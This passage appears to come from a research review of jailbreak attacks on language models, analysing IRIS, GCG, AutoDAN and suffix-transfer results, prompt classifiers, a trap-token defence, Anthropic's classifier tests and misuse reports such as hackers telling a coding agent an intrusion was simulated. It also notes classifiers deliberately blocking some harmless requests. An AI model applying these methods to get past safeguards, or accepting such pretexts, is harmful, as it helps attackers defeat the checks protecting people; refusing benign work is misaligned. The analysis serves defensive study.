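where each probability assumes that the prompt got through the previous stage. Suppose an internal signal raises the model's compliance from 40% to 80%. With no filters, the attacker gains 40 successes per 100 attempts. If the two filters together let through only 1% of attempts, success rises from 0.4% to 0.8%. The attack is still twice as good, but the attacker gains only one success in 250 attempts.

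### The filter and the model on o1-mini

Huang and colleagues tested IRIS on o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Its interface returned an error when a filter rejected a prompt, so they could count blocked prompts separately from refusals. The counts add up to 2,500 attempts, presumably 50 attack texts each tried on 50 requests.

| Outcome | Attempts | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped by the filter | 1,023 | 40.9 |
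| Refused by the model | 939 | 37.6 |
| Successful | 538 | 21.5 |

The filter stopped slightly more attempts than the model did. Even if the attack texts had eliminated every refusal, at most 59.1% of the attempts could have succeeded.

That 59.1% comes from the 1,477 attempts that passed the filter, but the paper gives the share as 47.86%. The published figure matches a different calculation:

$$\frac{939}{939 + 1023} \approx 47.86\%$$

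This is the share of failed attempts that the model refused, so Huang and colleagues probably left successful attempts out of the total by mistake. Their other rate, 36.43% success among attempts that passed the filter, matches the counts.

The best single text passed the filter on 48 of 50 AdvBench requests and succeeded on 27, or 56% of those that passed. It was about 1.6 times as likely as the average text to pass the filter, and 1.5 times as likely to succeed once it had. At least as much of its advantage therefore came from passing the filter as from overcoming the model's refusals, although the refusal term rewards a text only for weakening refusal.

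Choosing the best of 50 texts could explain this. If Huang and colleagues chose based on o1-mini's replies, they would have favoured texts that happened to pass its filter. An attacker who chose a text using only the surrogate would not have this advantage.

Huang and colleagues expect that IRIS would have done better without the filter. If the blocked attempts had succeeded as often as the others, the average text's success rate would have risen from 21.5% to 36.4%, but the best text's rate would have risen only from 54% to about 56%.

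Reasoning before answering gave o1-preview and o3-mini limited protection. On AdvBench, the best IRIS texts succeeded on 48% of requests to o1-preview, close to their rate on GPT-4, and on a higher share of requests to o3-mini. Huang and colleagues saw the filter on OpenAI's o1 interface, so it may explain some of o1-preview's resistance.

Whether the model has a system prompt can matter more. In the same paper, AutoDAN's success rate in one comparison was 0% with a system prompt and 32% without one.

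### Filters that read the prompt

The filter on o1-mini was OpenAI's own, and outside researchers can't examine it. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026; later renamed Snare) tested several public filters on three open models, using JailbreakBench's 100 requests. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the three models. "Transfer" is an attack designed to produce suffixes that carry over to other models, and JSAA improves a suffix through random changes. None of the attacks is mechanism-guided.

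| Attack | No filter (%) | Improbable-text filter (%) | Llama Guard on the prompt (%) | WildGuard on the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 35 | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | 46 | 46 | 31 | 2 |
| Transfer | 69 | 38 | 37 | 0 |
| JSAA | 85 | 85 | 40 | 0 |

The filter for improbable text stopped most GCG suffixes but no AutoDAN prompts, which are readable. The strongest version of IRIS on ordinary models uses AutoDAN, so it would probably pass this filter too. WildGuard, a safety classifier that classifies prompts by their meaning, stopped nearly everything. It is separate from the target model, so changing how the target represents a request doesn't directly change WildGuard's classification.

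But the attack text also reaches the classifier and could mislead it. Huang and colleagues report that their automatic judges missed harmful replies two to three times as often for IRIS as for other attacks. Their main judge, Llama Guard 2, read the attack text along with the request and the reply. They suggest that optimising the text may have made it more likely to mislead this classifier. Replies in foreign languages may also have contributed.

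WildGuard got its near-perfect results against attacks prepared without it in place. An attacker who searched for text that fooled both WildGuard and the target model would probably do better. WildGuard also added about 2.3 seconds per request and needed 29 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a provider has to weigh against the harm that screening prevents.

### Suffix transfer measured in 2026

Du and colleagues also tried suffixes from the Transfer attack on three closed models. The table gives success rates in per cent on 100 requests, as judged by GPT-4o. The second column shows how well the attack worked on the surrogate.

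| Surrogate | On the surrogate | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89 | 22 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama-3 8B | 38 | 20 | 14 | 11 |
| Vicuna 13B | 81 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The attacks lost most of their success when transferred from the surrogate models, and success on a surrogate was a poor predictor of success on other models. Suffixes from Llama-3, the hardest of the three surrogates to attack, transferred best on average, consistent with earlier evidence that attacks transfer better from resistant models.

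The 2023 findings on transfer from Vicuna are dated. That year, Zou and colleagues' best-known single suffix, prepared on Vicuna and Guanaco, worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5. In Du and colleagues' tests, the Vicuna suffixes worked on 2%. The two studies used different attacks and judges, so the drop doesn't cleanly measure how much GPT-3.5 improved. Du and colleagues' transfer results also don't include the plain request as a baseline, so a rate of 1% to 3% may be no better than sending the request without a suffix.

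Gemini 2.0 Flash was more vulnerable, with a 22% attack success rate, but the 95% interval is wide, from about 14% to 30%. In CASCADE, DSN suffixes also did better on a small Gemini model than on a small GPT model. Suffixes therefore still transfer to some models. But all these suffixes came from output-level objectives, so the results don't show whether adding a refusal term would have helped.

A small change to the target model can also break transfer. Du and colleagues propose a defence that fine-tunes a model so that a suffix search is drawn towards chosen rare tokens, which act as traps. The search should then either stall on harmless replies or produce a suffix that the provider can recognise. Suffixes that worked on the three original models never worked on the fine-tuned versions. A provider that regularly retrains its model might get some of this protection without setting traps.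 The test may overstate the protection, though, because the training and test requests came from the same set of 100.

The traps themselves give less protection against transfer attacks, because an attacker who searches on another surrogate never encounters them. When the surrogate had the traps, average attack success on the closed models fell from 15% to 11% for Llama-3, stayed the same for Qwen and rose slightly for Vicuna. Each average comes from 300 attempts, so the fall for Llama-3 could be due to chance.

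The main claim for the defence also needs correcting. The abstract gives an average success rate below 0.01%, but the results report 0.01 as a proportion, which is 1%. Even that figure leaves out harmful replies to prompts that contain a trap token. Counting those, the defended models gave harmful replies in 124 cases. If each of the five attacks was tried on all 100 requests to each model, the true rate was

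$$\frac{124}{5 \times 3 \times 100} \approx 8.3\%$$

The Transfer attack accounts for 91 of the 124, although its reported success is zero on every defended model. The defence would work as reported only if the provider also detected the trap tokens and blocked those prompts.

### Anthropic's tests of its own safeguards

The classifiers on some commercial products are now much harder to get past than the filter on o1-mini seems to have been. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage system. The first stage flags suspicious exchanges and passes them to a more powerful classifier, which examines the user's text and the model's reply together. This makes a jailbreak easier to recognise than examining the reply alone.

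People spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system, as Anthropic's researchers report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). No attack got answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. This test is much stricter than an attack success rate. If a text worked on 76% of requests, as the best IRIS text did on GPT-4o, and each question had the same independent chance, it would succeed on all eight with probability

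$$0.76^8 \approx 11\%$$

An attack could therefore get several harmful answers and still fail the test. In 2026, researchers also defeated classifiers without knowing anything about a model's internals.

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, are more recent but less detailed. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers one underlying model released with two levels of safeguards. Its summary reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1, the version for general use. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, reports the same for that model. Neither statement rules out less serious jailbreaks. They also don't name the attacks tried, so they give no success rate for suffixes transferred from open models.

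Both cards also describe a decision to block some harmless requests to widen the safety margin. An attack text can therefore fail because the classifier blocks requests on the subject broadly, even if the text suppresses refusal well.

According to the Opus 5.5 card, in tests of the model as an agent without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. An attacker gains less from suppressing refusals if the model already refuses less. The product also depends more on its other safeguards, so it matters whether a test includes the classifiers.

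In November 2026, Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's classifiers block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 and says the safeguards are just as robust.

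This arrangement complicates research on transfer because a tester who sends an attack to Fable may be scoring a reply from Opus 4.8. To measure what a refusal term adds, the tester would have to record which model answered and whether a classifier intervened.

Under the same arrangement, an internal signal could still help with some requests. AdvBench includes requests for fake news and hateful political speeches, which fall outside both areas Help Net Security describes. For these requests, the model's own refusal may provide more of the protection, so weakening it could matter more than for a request about biological weapons. An average over all of AdvBench would hide this difference.

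### Attacks outside the laboratory

In known cases of misuse, attackers have succeeded with a simple pretext. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that in August 2026 hackers used the Cursor coding agent to attack seven companies after telling it that the intrusion was simulated. The account does not suggest that they needed activations from an open model, but it is one brief report and provides little evidence about what other attackers do.

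Public claims of a jailbreak can be hard to assess, because when a product combines a model with classifiers, an unusual reply doesn't necessarily mean that the prompt got past the safeguards that matter. Soon after Fable 5 became generally available, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak.

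Providers can also respond to a particular technique without retraining the whole model. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, describes a new classifier for Fable 5 that blocks, in over 99% of cases, the jailbreak technique that had led the United States to impose export controls. Providers could respond the same way to a mechanism-guided jailbreak text that became widely known.

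If misuse reports never mentioned a mechanism-guided attack, that would be weak evidence that nobody uses one, because a provider sees the text of a request but not the search that produced it. A provider can infer a suffix search from gibberish at the end of a request, but not whether the search used a refusal direction. A prompt from AutoDAN with the refusal term can look like one that a person wrote.

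Reports also cover only the misuse that a provider detects and chooses to publish. In an invented example, five attackers use mechanism-guided text. The provider recognises the method in one case in ten and publishes one in five of the cases it recognises. The chance that no report mentions such an attack is

$$(1 - 0.1 \times 0.2)^5 \approx 90\%$$

There would probably be no reports, even though all five attacks took place. We would learn more if providers searched systematically for these texts and said how many they could expect to detect.

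### The risk of publishing these attacks

Arditi and colleagues judged that their method, erasing the refusal direction, made it slightly easier to jailbreak open models but did not substantially change the risk of releasing a model's weights. People could already remove refusals by fine-tuning. For someone who has the weights, erasing the refusal direction is also simpler and more reliable than searching for a suffix that has the same effect.

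That argument is convincing for open models, but an attacker can't edit a closed one. Publishing a transfer attack could add to the risk from closed models if the attack works on current products and the closed model gives more dangerous help than an open model with its refusals removed. The second condition matters because someone who can get equally useful help from an edited open model has little reason to face a provider's classifiers and account checks.

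Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques produce harmful behaviour in closed commercial models, and say they published them for research, in the hope of improving defences. They argue that commercial models were designed to stop only weaker, handwritten attacks. That criticism fits the systems of 2024 better than products with classifiers that examine whole exchanges.

The paper also prints several attack texts prepared on Llama-3. Providers can add those exact texts to their filters, so the examples should lose their value quickly. The method will stay useful longer, because an attacker can rerun the search on a newer open model and produce text that isn't in any filter.
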